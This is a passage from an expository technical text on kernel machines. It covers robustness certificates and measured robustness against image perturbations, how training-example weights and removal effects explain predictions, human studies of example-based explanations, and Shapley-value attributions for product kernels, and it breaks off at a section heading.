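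Interval arithmetic avoids the grid by bounding each contribution separately. For inputs between 1.74 and 2.26, the contributions of the examples at 0, 1 and 3 are at least −0.051, 0.944 and −0.885. These lower bounds add up to slightly more than zero, which certifies a radius of 0.26, compared with 0.25 from the norm. The method is still conservative, because it adds the lowest values of the contributions even if no single input produces them all.

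Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, reduce this problem with affine forms, which track how quantities depend on the same input coordinates. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of −2 to 2, while an affine form gives exactly zero. In their example, a classifier with a degree-2 polynomial kernel and four support vectors assigns (5, 1) to the positive class. When both coordinates can change by up to 1, interval arithmetic puts the output between −9.2 and 12.7. This range includes both signs, so it doesn't prove that the class stays the same. Affine forms put the output between 0.2 and 3.1, so no such change can alter the class.

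Their verifier, SAVer, is sound but incomplete for nonlinear kernels. If it certifies an input, no allowed change alters the predicted class, but an input it fails to certify may still be safe. Ranzato and Zanella compared it with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table shows the percentage of images certified at each limit on the change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

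| Limit per pixel | Gaussian support vector machine | Degree-9 polynomial support vector machine | Network trained against attacks | Network with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 98.9 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 97.8 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 96.7 | 80 | 10 |

The comparison is approximate because Ranzato and Zanella estimated the network percentages from charts in another paper. A low percentage may reflect a weak verifier rather than a fragile network. The result dates from 2019, so it does not cover newer network verifiers. Certification was harder on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Gaussian support vector machines trained on more examples also had lower certified percentages.

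A certificate also doesn't prove that the predicted class is correct. Ranzato and Zanella ran SAVer on misclassified images and certified some of them, which means the model gave the same wrong answer throughout the region. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) instead uses Lagrangian duality for the worst-case problem, replacing a difficult minimisation with an easier problem whose value never exceeds the true minimum. A positive value therefore certifies a positive output.

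Neural networks also have Lipschitz bounds. A simple one multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. For ten layers with a factor of 2 each, the bound is 1,024, even if the network's output never changes nearly that fast. Exact verifiers also exist for some networks. Reluplex (2017) handles those whose units output the larger of zero and their input, but the computation can become infeasible for large networks. Kernel machines have the advantage that one formula gives the norm exactly, but neither this formula nor the convexity of the fitting problem makes the worst input easy to find.

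### Robustness measured by attacks

Many studies test robustness with attacks, which search for a small change that makes the model misclassify an input. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack may miss a harmful change, so robust accuracy measured with attacks can be too high but, apart from sampling error, never too low, while certified robust accuracy can only be too low.

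Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made the broadest such comparison of kernel machines with neural networks in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, using five image data sets and three tabular ones. They tested kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and support vector machines, mostly with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. They also tested recursive feature machines, which learn their kernel from the data, and approximate kernel machines built from random features. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, and some were trained adversarially, with attacked inputs added during fitting. For each type of model, they chose the settings with the best accuracy on unaltered validation data.

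Their two main image attacks followed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and they reported the lower accuracy. The table shows results for Fashion-MNIST, in per cent, with limits on how much each pixel could change. None of these models had adversarial training.

| Model | No attack | Up to 8/255 | Up to 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 |
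| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, a much larger one | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Yadav and colleagues report that kernel machines outperformed networks with standard training by up to about 40 percentage points in tasks with many classes and 70 in tasks with two. The 70-point gap was between Gaussian kernel logistic regression and a fully connected network when distinguishing T-shirts from bags with changes of up to 20/255.

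Some kernel machines also did better than adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4 per cent accuracy under changes of up to 40/255, compared with 28.0 per cent for an adversarially trained LeNet. The network had been trained against changes of only 16/255. Some figures at this attack strength need checking, because the main text gives 16.2 per cent for the Gaussian support vector machine and the appendix gives 3.9 per cent.

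Averages can hide differences between inputs, so Yadav and colleagues also tested 388 random Fashion-MNIST test images that all the models classified correctly. For each model and image, they used attacks to search for the smallest change that caused an error. The median change was larger for kernel logistic regression than for either adversarially trained network. The attacks may have missed smaller changes, so they give only an upper limit on the true minimum.

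Testing with a single attack can overstate a model's robustness, as Yadav and colleagues found with their random-feature models. On KMNIST, a model approximating the Laplacian kernel was 84.6 per cent accurate under a gradient attack with changes of up to 8/255. A second attack, which estimated the gradient from the model's outputs, reduced accuracy to 30.1 per cent. The model's exact gradients had been a poor guide to harmful changes, a problem known as gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues ran the same check on the exact kernel machines and found no sign of gradient masking. This makes the results for those machines more credible, but a stronger attack could still lower their measured accuracy.

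The kernel machines were not always more robust. On Adult, a data set for predicting income, the fully connected network kept 64.2 per cent accuracy under the weakest attack, compared with 51.2 per cent for kernel ridge regression. The differences on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were much smaller than on Fashion-MNIST, and LeNet was more robust than the kernel machines to limited changes in each pixel. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple data sets and provide no theoretical guarantee.

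Yadav and colleagues report that an earlier thesis, by Wang in 2021, concluded that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. In 2017, Han and Rubinstein found that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness made Gaussian support vector machines much harder to attack. Yadav and colleagues attribute robustness partly to proper tuning, but their own Gaussian machine still fell to 8.3 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, so using a kernel is not enough to make a classifier robust.

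The norm bound does not explain these measurements. For a fixed norm, a shorter length scale lets a function change faster, yet shorter length scales often made Laplacian kernel ridge regression more robust in the experiments. The Laplacian kernel also gives weaker certificates than the Gaussian for small changes, but Laplacian kernel ridge regression was often more robust than Gaussian. The bound covers the most sensitive function with a given norm, and the fitted function can be much less sensitive.

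## Do the weights on training examples explain a prediction?

Each prediction of a kernel machine comes with an explanation in the form of a list of training examples and the amount each contributes, with the amounts summing to the output. In the three-input example with λ = 0.1, the prediction at x = 2 is 0.530, and the examples at 0, 1 and 3 contribute −0.031, 1.267 and −0.706. The list is complete because the prediction is computed from these three terms alone. Anyone who has the kernel, the training inputs and the coefficients can recompute every term.

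There is some evidence that people benefit from this kind of exactness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict an AI system's decisions, with explanations and feedback during 20 practice trials. Only the group that received fully correct explanations did better than chance during practice. Results in the 85, 70 and 55 per cent correctness groups were compatible with guessing.

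### Contribution and removal effect

The example at 0 contributes a negative term to the prediction at x = 2. Yet deleting the example and refitting lowers the prediction from 0.530 to 0.491, so including it in the training data raises the prediction.

The sign reverses because the coefficients are fitted jointly. Without the example at 0, the function is 1.176 there, above the label of 1. Adding the example lowers the function at 0, which requires a negative coefficient. The new negative term also lowers the function at 1, where the label is 2, so the coefficient at 1 rises from 1.960 to 2.089 to compensate. At x = 2, the new term subtracts 0.031 and a small change in the coefficient at 3 subtracts 0.008, but the larger coefficient at 1 adds 0.078, for a net rise of 0.039.

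In kernel ridge regression, dropping example i's term without refitting changes the prediction at x by −aᵢk(x, xᵢ). Deleting the example and refitting changes it by −aᵢsᵢ(x), which follows from the leave-one-out formula. Here sᵢ(x) is the part of the similarity k(x, xᵢ) that the other examples do not account for. It is calculated by fitting kernel ridge regression, with the same λ, to the values of k(·, xᵢ) at the other training inputs, then subtracting the fitted value at x from k(x, xᵢ). For example, training input 0 has similarities of 0.607 and 0.011 to the other training inputs, 1 and 3. The fit to these values predicts a similarity of 0.303 at x = 2, but the actual similarity is 0.135, so s is −0.168. Because s and the kernel value have opposite signs, deleting input 0 and refitting moves the prediction in the opposite direction from dropping its term.

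The label weights introduced earlier also account exactly for the prediction, because the prediction is the sum of each label times its weight. The table compares the three quantities at x = 2.

| Quantity | Example at 0 | Example at 1 | Example at 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | −0.031 | 1.267 | −0.706 | 0.530 |
| Label times its weight | −0.220 | 1.228 | −0.478 | 0.530 |
| Removal effect | −0.039 | −0.962 | 0.600 | −0.401 |

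The contribution shows how the fitted formula produces this output. The label weight measures how the prediction would respond to a corrected label, and the removal effect measures how the prediction would change if the example had never been in the training data. Someone who asks whether a disputed record affected a decision about them needs the removal effect, because the contribution can have the wrong sign. However, the removal effects of individual examples do not add up to the effect of removing them all. Here they sum to −0.401, but deleting all three examples would change the prediction by −0.530, to zero.

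### Can axioms select the right account?

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, set out six conditions for any method that scores each training example's effect on a prediction:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the prediction.
- **Self-explanation.** An example with a score of zero at its own input has a score of zero at every input.
- **Symmetric zero.** Take two examples with non-zero scores at their own inputs. If the first has a score of zero at the second's input, the second has a score of zero at the first's.
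- **Symmetric cycle.** Around any loop of training examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions.
- **Continuity.** The scores do not jump when the new input changes slightly.
- **Irreducibility.** For any group of training examples, the table of their scores at one another's inputs has a non-negative determinant.

Tsai and colleagues prove that a method satisfies the last five conditions exactly when every score has the form αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where αᵢ is a global importance that does not depend on the new input and K is a continuous kernel. They call such methods generalised representers. Efficiency then requires the model to be a weighted sum of the functions K(xᵢ, ·). A kernel machine without a constant meets this requirement with its own kernel. For other models, they fit a kernel machine to the model's outputs, so the scores add up to those outputs only approximately.

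The contributions of a kernel machine have this form, but so do the other two rows of the table. When K, the Gram matrix, is invertible, the label weight wᵢ(x) is the value at xᵢ and x of another kernel,

k̃(x, z) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(K + λI)⁻¹k(z)

With this kernel, the importance is the label yᵢ in the second row and the negative of the leave-one-out residual in the third. The first two rows also satisfy efficiency, but they score the example at 0 differently, with −0.031 in the first row and −0.220 in the second. The theorem therefore restricts the form of the scores but doesn't determine which scores to use.

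The irreducibility condition is also a problem as written. For a single example, the determinant is the example's score at its own input, so the condition requires that score to be nonnegative. The example at 0 violates this requirement because it contributes −0.231 to the output at its own input, even though the theorem allows negative importances.

Tsai and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing training examples. They deleted the examples with the most negative scores, retrained small neural networks and measured how much the output rose. The most useful kernel depended on the data. On CIFAR-10, the average rise was 2.26 with a kernel computed from the network's last layer and 3.46 with the kernel implicit in influence functions, compared with 0.14 for deleting random examples. On the two text data sets, a kernel computed from the gradients of all the network's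 parameters did best.

### Long lists, cancellation and arbitrary coefficients

Even when the contribution is the right quantity, the list of contributions may be too long for a person to use. Kernel ridge regression gives almost every training example a non-zero coefficient, so a model trained on 10,000 examples has about 10,000 terms per prediction. If 9,900 of them contribute 0.0001 each, together they add 0.99 to the output, but none would appear near the top of a ranked list.

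Terms with opposite signs make the ranking harder to interpret. In the three-input example, the example at 1 contributes 239 per cent of the prediction at x = 2. Near-duplicates can cause much larger cancellations. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and 1.1, with labels 2 and 1.5, and the kernel is Gaussian with length scale 1. With λ = 0.001, the prediction at 1.05 is 1.75, but the contributions are 42.6 and −40.8. They are large because the function has to change by almost 0.5 between two inputs with a kernel value of 0.995. With λ = 0.1, the contributions shrink to 3.21 and −1.54 and the prediction falls to 1.67, but the function fits both labels less closely.

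If the Gram matrix is singular, different coefficients can give the same function, so the contributions are not unique. This always happens with the kernel (x·z)² on two coordinates when there are more than three examples, because the kernel has only three features. In the earlier problem with two red points and two blue ones, the simple classifier has the output 8 at the input (2, 1). Each red point has a coefficient of ½ and contributes 4.5, and each blue point contributes −0.5. We could instead give one red point a coefficient of 1 and the other 0, so that the first contributes 9 and the second nothing. Both explanations describe the same function exactly. Tsai and colleagues use the sensible convention of choosing coefficients proportional to the slope of the loss at each example.

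A Gaussian kernel gives unique coefficients when the inputs are distinct, but the coefficients of very close inputs can still be almost interchangeable. For example, with length scale 1, moving one unit of coefficient from the input 1 to the input 1.01 changes no prediction by more than 0.01.

The explanation also depends on the choice of kernel. The next table shows exact fits using two kernels, both with length scale 1, to the three labels of the shared example.

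| Kernel | Contribution of 0 | Contribution of 1 | Contribution of 3 | Prediction at 2 | Prediction at 2 without the example at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.066 | 1.501 | −0.806 | 0.629 | 0.534 |
| Laplacian | 0.041 | 0.759 | −0.476 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

Both models reproduce every label, so the training data give no reason to prefer one over the other. Yet the example at 0 contributes negatively in one and positively in the other. In the Laplacian model, deleting this example does not change the prediction at 2, because a prediction from an exact one-dimensional fit with this kernel depends only on the nearest training input on each side, even though the sum includes a term for every example.

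### Shorter lists

Support vector machines shorten the list because only the support vectors have terms. In a model without an unpenalised constant, the contribution and removal effect of every other example are both zero. But the list can still be long when classes overlap, and the support vectors are often unrepresentative of their class. For example, a wrongly labelled example usually gets the largest coefficient the method allows. A reader looking for typical cases may instead see borderline cases and errors.

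Another option is to write the function as a sum of kernel terms at only a few points, called landmarks. Suppose we allow only the terms k(·, 1) and k(·, 3) in the shared example but still fit all three labels with λ = 0.1. The coefficients become 1.884 and −1.132, and the prediction at 2 falls from 0.530 to 0.456. The shorter sum is exact for the new model but only approximates the old one. It also doesn't show the influence of the example at 0, which has no term but whose label helped determine the two coefficients. Deleting that example raises the new model's prediction to 0.491.

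A simpler option is to keep the original model and show only its largest terms. For a kernel machine, we can state exactly how much the omitted terms add, so the reader knows how incomplete the list is. But the largest terms may still inform the reader poorly. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studied the same choice for three language models with up to about a billion parameters, selecting between 1 and 25 training examples to explain an output. Each selection was scored by how well a weighted combination of its examples' loss gradients reproduced the gradient for the output. Common strategies, such as taking the examples with the highest estimated influence, often scored worse than random selection. Schoenegger and Roth point out that the top examples tend to be outliers that rank highly for many outputs, or to repeat one another. They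 propose selecting examples both for their influence and for how well they represent the other influential examples.

Their score requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so that irrelevant examples cannot cancel. Nadaraya–Watson averaging imposes the same requirement on the model. Deleting an example with weight wᵢ changes the average by wᵢ(f(x) − yᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ), so an example raises the prediction if its label is above it and lowers the prediction if its label is below it. At x = 2, where the average is 0.550 and the example at 0 has a weight of 0.100, deleting that example changes the average by −0.05. This effect is much easier to understand than the effect of deleting an example from a joint fit. However, the prediction cannot leave the range of the training labels, and the stability and uniqueness results for regularised fits do not cover Nadaraya–Watson averaging.

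### Kernel averages in tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network, pre-trained on many tables, that receives a whole training table along with new rows and predicts the new labels without further training. This is called in-context learning. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final layers of such a model, TabICL, with a weighted average of the training labels. The network turns each row into a vector of 512 numbers, called its embedding, and the weights depend on the embeddings. They call the method KernelICL and place models on a scale with four levels:

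- **Level 0, opaque.** The prediction can be any function of the input and the training data.
- **Level 1, mechanistic.** The prediction is an average of the training labels with non-negative weights.
- **Level 2, geometric.** The model also embeds training rows and new rows in the same way, so the weights measure similarity in one common space.
- **Level 3, distance-based.** The weights also depend only on the distance between the embeddings.

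Kernel ridge regression does not reach level 1 on this scale because some of its label weights are negative. The levels therefore measure how directly a person can read a prediction as an average of cases, not whether theorems about the model exist.

The training examples behind a prediction are easier to inspect when fewer of them have substantial weight. Miftachov and colleagues measure how widely the weight is spread with the perplexity exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ), which is 5 if five examples have equal weight and the rest have none. The weights 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 from the shared example have a perplexity of 2.58. The measure does not work for kernel contributions because they can be negative. The relative perplexity is the perplexity divided by the number of training examples. The table shows average results on 55 data sets with two classes.

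| Final step | Accuracy (%) | Relative perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network layers | 82.91 | – |
| Gaussian weights | 82.87 | 28.6 |
| Dot-product weights | 82.88 | 28.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, number tuned | 82.79 | 11.9 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28 | 0.28 |

The first row is a control with the same embedding architecture and fine-tuning procedure, so the weighted average itself lowers accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points. The original TabICL reached 83.05 per cent accuracy, or 83.33 per cent when it averaged 32 versions of its prediction. Miftachov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the tuned kernel versions and TabICL. But the versions that match its accuracy are hard to inspect. With 10,000 training examples, a relative perplexity of 28.6 per cent would correspond to 2,860 equally weighted examples. Limiting the explanation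 to five examples lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

A person can see which five patients determined a prediction, but not why the network's embedding placed them close to the new patient. On a diabetes data set, Miftachov and colleagues found that the selected neighbours were much more alike in blood glucose and body mass index than neighbours chosen by ordinary distance, and less alike in insulin and skin thickness. They note that glucose and body mass index are the main risk factors in the medical literature, but that clinical validation is needed to show whether the network has learned anything causal.

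The embedding also depends on the entire training table, including its labels. Deleting one patient can therefore change the weights of all the others, so finding the effect of the deletion requires rerunning the model.

### Do examples help people?

Experiments with human participants measure at least three abilities: predicting what a model will do, noticing its errors, and making better decisions with its help. Results for example-based explanations are mixed on all three.

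Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked 631 people to predict which of two categories an image classifier would choose. Showing training examples made no significant difference overall, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Among people who saw examples, those shown carefully chosen ones predicted the classifier's choices better than those shown random ones, but only on images it classified correctly. Participants tended to assume the classifier would agree with their own judgement, and the examples did little to correct this when the classifier was wrong.

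Examples can even make errors look more reasonable. In an experiment with 165 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that a classifier's mistakes were rated as more correct with example-based explanations (1.82 on average) than without them (1.62). The choice of examples also matters. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 people digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script, with three training images for each. People judged the classifier's answers correctly 70 per cent of the time when the images were typical of the predicted class, and 65 per cent when they were the nearest neighbours. This is evidence against presenting the examples with the highest kernel values by default. The experiment had no group without examples, so it did not test whether examples are better than none.

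Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, gave 288 people loan applications and one of six kinds of assistance, including three nearest neighbours. Decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that examples improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but explanations added little in judging sentiment. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports no improvement from examples in text classification. The survey and the reanalysis may partly rely on the same experiment, so they may not be independent evidence.

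There appears to be no controlled study of whether people predict or correct a kernel machine better when they see its signed contributions. The closest parallel is *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), which tested explanations of a linear text classifier, whose output is a weighted sum over words. Participants could edit texts and watch the predictions and explanations change, but the explanations did not help them predict the model's output on new texts. A kernel expansion could be even harder to use, because the reader must judge each example's similarity to the new input as well as add up the terms.

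## Can a prediction be divided among the input features?

Someone refused a loan may want to know whether their income or their debts counted against them, and a list of similar applicants shows this only indirectly. With a linear kernel the answer is easy to find, because the prediction Σᵢ aᵢ x·xᵢ equals w·x, where w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, so feature j adds wⱼxⱼ. A Gaussian kernel instead multiplies one similarity per feature, for example 0.607 × 0.135 = 0.082, and there is no obvious way to divide the 0.082 between the two features.

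### What length scales reveal

A common first step, known as automatic relevance determination, is to give each feature j its own length scale ℓⱼ and compare the length scales after fitting. An infinite ℓⱼ would remove feature j from the kernel, so practitioners often treat 1/ℓⱼ as the feature's importance.

The slope of a Gaussian kernel machine along feature j is at most ‖f‖/ℓⱼ, as noted earlier. This bound supports only a weaker claim, because a long length scale does not rule out a large effect when the norm is also large.

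A short length scale does not prove that a feature is important. In simulations averaged over 200 data sets, *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) found that short length scales reflected nonlinear effects rather than high predictive relevance. *Sparsity by Default* (2026) explains that the length scale measures how quickly the function varies, so a small ripple can get a shorter length scale than a large straight-line effect. It also warns that fitting many length scales to few examples can overfit. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) notes that the data do not identify the length scales well, only their ratios to the function's overall scale.

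Even a reliable length scale would describe the model as a whole. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) object in *RKHS-SHAP* that length scales cannot explain an individual prediction and are hard to compare across different types of data, such as a yes-or-no answer and an age. The average gradient outer product, which summarises how steeply the output changes in each direction, also describes the whole model.

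### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. To apply it to a prediction, we treat the features as players and choose a value v(S) for every subset S of the features, meaning the output when only the features in S are known. We then reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change in v. The change can depend on the order, so the Shapley value φⱼ is the average over all orders. For d features,

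φⱼ = Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain j. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus v(∅), the value with nothing known. For a given v, this is the only rule that adds up in this way, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never changes v, and is linear in v.

The rule does not specify v, and a model cannot run with some of its inputs missing. The interventional version of v fills in the unknown features with values from a set of background inputs, regardless of the known features, and averages the outputs. The observational version averages the outputs over the values that the unknown features tend to have given the values of the known ones.

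### Shapley values for a product kernel

RKHS-SHAP computes both versions for kernel machines. If the kernel is a product of one kernel per feature, as the Gaussian kernel is, it can be written as k_S k_R, where k_S is the product over the known features and k_R is the product over the rest.

1. The model's output at x is Σᵢ aᵢ k_S(x, xᵢ) k_R(x, xᵢ).
2. Replacing the unknown features of x with those of a background input b changes only the last factor, to k_R(b, xᵢ).
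3. Averaging over m background inputs therefore gives the interventional value

v(S) = Σᵢ aᵢ · k_S(x, xᵢ) · (1/m) Σ_b k_R(b, xᵢ)

Each training example contributes the product of its coefficient, its similarity to x on the known features, and its average similarity on the rest. The average does not depend on x, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for every prediction.

For the observational version, Chau and colleagues replace the equal weights 1/m with the weights that a kernel ridge regression using only the known features would give to the labels when predicting at x. Background inputs that resemble x on those features therefore get more weight. Unlike earlier methods, this approach doesn't require estimating a separate probability distribution for every subset of features.

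Take two training examples with two features each: (0, 0) with label 2, and (1, 2) with label −1. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1 and λ = 0.1, the coefficients are 1.897 and −1.051. The prediction at a new input (0, 0) is 1.810, and the two training inputs serve as the background. If only feature 1 is known, the average similarity on feature 2 is (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568 for both examples. The interventional value is then

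1.897 × 1 × 0.568 − 1.051 × 0.607 × 0.568 = 0.715

The table gives the other values in the same way. For the observational column, the penalty in the weights is close to zero.

| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| Feature 1 known | 0.715 | 1.810 |
| Feature 2 known | 1.409 | 1.810 |
| Both known | 1.810 | 1.810 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 0.329 | 0.676 |
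| Shapley value of feature 2 | 1.023 | 0.676 |

In the interventional version, feature 1 adds 0.257 if we reveal it first and 0.401 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.329. Feature 2 gets about three times as much, because the two examples lie further apart on it. The observational version divides the credit equally, because feature 1 is 0 in the background data exactly when feature 2 is 0, and knowing either one is enough to identify the first example. Each column of Shapley values adds up to 1.353, the difference between 1.810 and 0.458 before rounding.

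### How stable and accurate are the values?

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes sharply between nearly identical inputs. Chau and colleagues prove a limit on such changes. A Shapley value is linear in f, so it is the inner product of f with an element of the RKHS that depends on x but not on f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the value can change by at most ‖f‖ times the distance that this element moves. For a Gaussian kernel and d features that each change by at most r, an interventional Shapley value changes by at most

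2‖f‖ · √(1 − exp(−dr²/2ℓ²))

The two-feature model has a norm of 2.09, so a change of 0.1 in both features moves either Shapley value by at most 0.42. With 100 features and the same norm, the bound would be 2.62, more than the prediction. The bound for the observational version also includes a number measuring how smoothly the unknown features vary with the known ones, and assumes this number is finite, which we cannot confirm from the data.

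To test accuracy, Chau and colleagues drew 3,000 points from banana-shaped distributions for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. For interventional values, RKHS-SHAP was much faster than KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method, and exactly as accurate, because the two are mathematically equivalent in this case. The "kernel" in KernelSHAP's name is unrelated to the kernels discussed here. For observational values, RKHS-SHAP was more accurate on every distribution than a method that assumes normally distributed features.

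During training, they also penalised the Shapley values of a sensitive feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with another feature. When they penalised the interventional values, sensitive information still entered the model through the correlated feature. Penalising the observational values reduced the correlated feature's contribution too. These were simulations with known answers, and they give little evidence of how well the estimates work on real data with many dependent features.

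### Exact algorithms

RKHS-SHAP computes each v(S) directly, but d features have 2^d subsets, so in practice it samples subsets and fits the Shapley values by regression. Sampling can be very inaccurate. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) reports the error for a support vector regression with 50 features. With 10,000 sampled subsets, the relative errors of the 50 values added up to more than 1. With 100,000, the sum fell to about 0.05. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel* (Feldmann and Bajorath, 2022) reports only a limited correlation between exact values and the usual approximations in a chemical classification task.

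For product kernels, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet avoid sampling with an algorithm called PKeX-Shapley, which computes all d exact values in time proportional to d²n, where n is the number of training examples. However, it uses a different v, so its values can differ from those found by averaging over background inputs, even though both are exact. It replaces the similarity on each unknown feature with 1, as if every training example matched x on that feature. In the two-feature case, the Shapley values become 0.235 and 0.730, which add up to the prediction minus the sum of the coefficients.

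Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, cover both choices of v with one formula. Let uⱼ be the similarity between x and a training example on feature j. When unknown similarities are set to 1, that example adds to the Shapley value of feature j its coefficient times

(uⱼ − 1) · ∫ Π (1 − t + t·u_l) dt

where t runs from 0 to 1 and the product runs over all features l other than j. The expression in brackets is the expected factor if feature l is known with probability t, and averaging over t reproduces Shapley's weights. In the two-feature case, the example at (0, 0) adds nothing because its similarities to x are 1. The example at (1, 2) adds −1.051 × (0.607 − 1) × (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.235 to feature 1, as before.

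The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so a weighted sum of its values at ⌈d/2⌉ suitable points gives the integral exactly. Far fewer points are often enough, and the algorithm calculates in advance how many it needs for a chosen accuracy. With q points and m background inputs, the interventional version takes time proportional to n·m·d·q. The table shows the median time in seconds to explain one prediction from kernel ridge regression. All timings are from the same processor, with unknown similarities set to 1 and a tolerance of one millionth for QuadraSHAP.

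| Features | PKeX-Shapley | QuadraSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 17.5 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 79.4 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | over 300 | 0.30 |

The accuracy guarantee excludes rounding errors and the error from using a finite background sample to represent a population.

### Kernels that split by design

We can also choose a kernel that makes the learned function a sum of simpler functions that are easier to interpret. If the kernel is a sum of one kernel per feature, the learned function is a sum of functions fⱼ(xⱼ) = Σᵢ aᵢ kⱼ(xⱼ, xᵢⱼ), and we can plot each one. But such a model cannot represent interactions, so it could not learn the classifier 4x₁x₂ that separated the red and blue points. One form of ANOVA kernel multiplies the terms 1 + kⱼ instead. For two features this gives 1 + k₁ + k₂ + k₁k₂, and every learned function is a constant plus f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂) and an interaction f₁₂(x₁,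 x₂). With d features there are 2^d terms. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) showed how to evaluate a kernel with all these interactions efficiently.

The split is not unique without a further condition. For example,

4x₁x₂ = 4 + 4(x₁ − 1) + 4(x₂ − 1) + 4(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

At the input (2, 1), the output is 8. On the left, all of it comes from the interaction. On the right, 4 comes from the constant, 4 from feature 1, and nothing from feature 2 or the interaction.

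Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) removes the ambiguity by requiring every term except the constant to average to zero over each of its features. If the features are independent, this requirement determines each term. Averaging the function over both features leaves only the constant. Averaging over x₂ alone leaves the constant plus f₁, and averaging over x₁ alone leaves the constant plus f₂. The remainder is the interaction. The main effects of a function can therefore differ between populations. The left-hand split of 4x₁x₂ is correct if both features average 0, and the right-hand one is correct if both average 1.

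Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, build this condition into the kernel. For each feature, they replace k(x, z) with

k(x, z) − m(x)m(z)/M

where m(x) is the average of k(x, ·) over the distribution of the feature and M is the average of m. The new kernel averages to zero in each argument, and so does every weighted sum of it. They call the result the orthogonal additive kernel, and measure each term's importance by its share of the variance of the function.

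The earlier method of Duvenaud and colleagues needed an interaction of all eight features in the pumadyn data set. Lu and colleagues matched its performance with three terms, two for single features and one for a pair, which explained over 99 per cent of the function's variance. On SUSY, a physics data set with five million examples, their model reached its best score with ten terms, 0.865 compared with 0.867 for the best neural network. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. With about five terms, the model scored 0.856 at predicting which customers would leave a bank, compared with 0.853 for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

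The next table shows their averages over 24 regression and 29 classification data sets.

| Model | Regression error | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal additive kernel | 0.475 | 87.2 |
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 0.478 | 85.9 |
| Support vector machine | 0.484 | 85.7 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.455 | 87.0 |
| Neural network | 0.445 | 86.3 |

The readable model was at least as accurate as the two other kernel methods, but trees and networks had lower regression errors. The last three models ran with default settings, so tuning might have improved them.

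Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent features. If two features always rise and fall together, the data cannot show which is responsible for an effect, and how the method divides the effect between them depends on the kernel and the penalty.

A functional ANOVA split also makes Shapley values easy to understand. If v(S) is the sum of all terms that involve only features in S, Shapley values divide each term equally among its features. With two features, feature 1 gets f₁ plus half of f₁₂. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) computes these values and their uncertainty for Gaussian processes in time that grows with the square of the number of features.

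### Rewriting a kernel machine as a linear model

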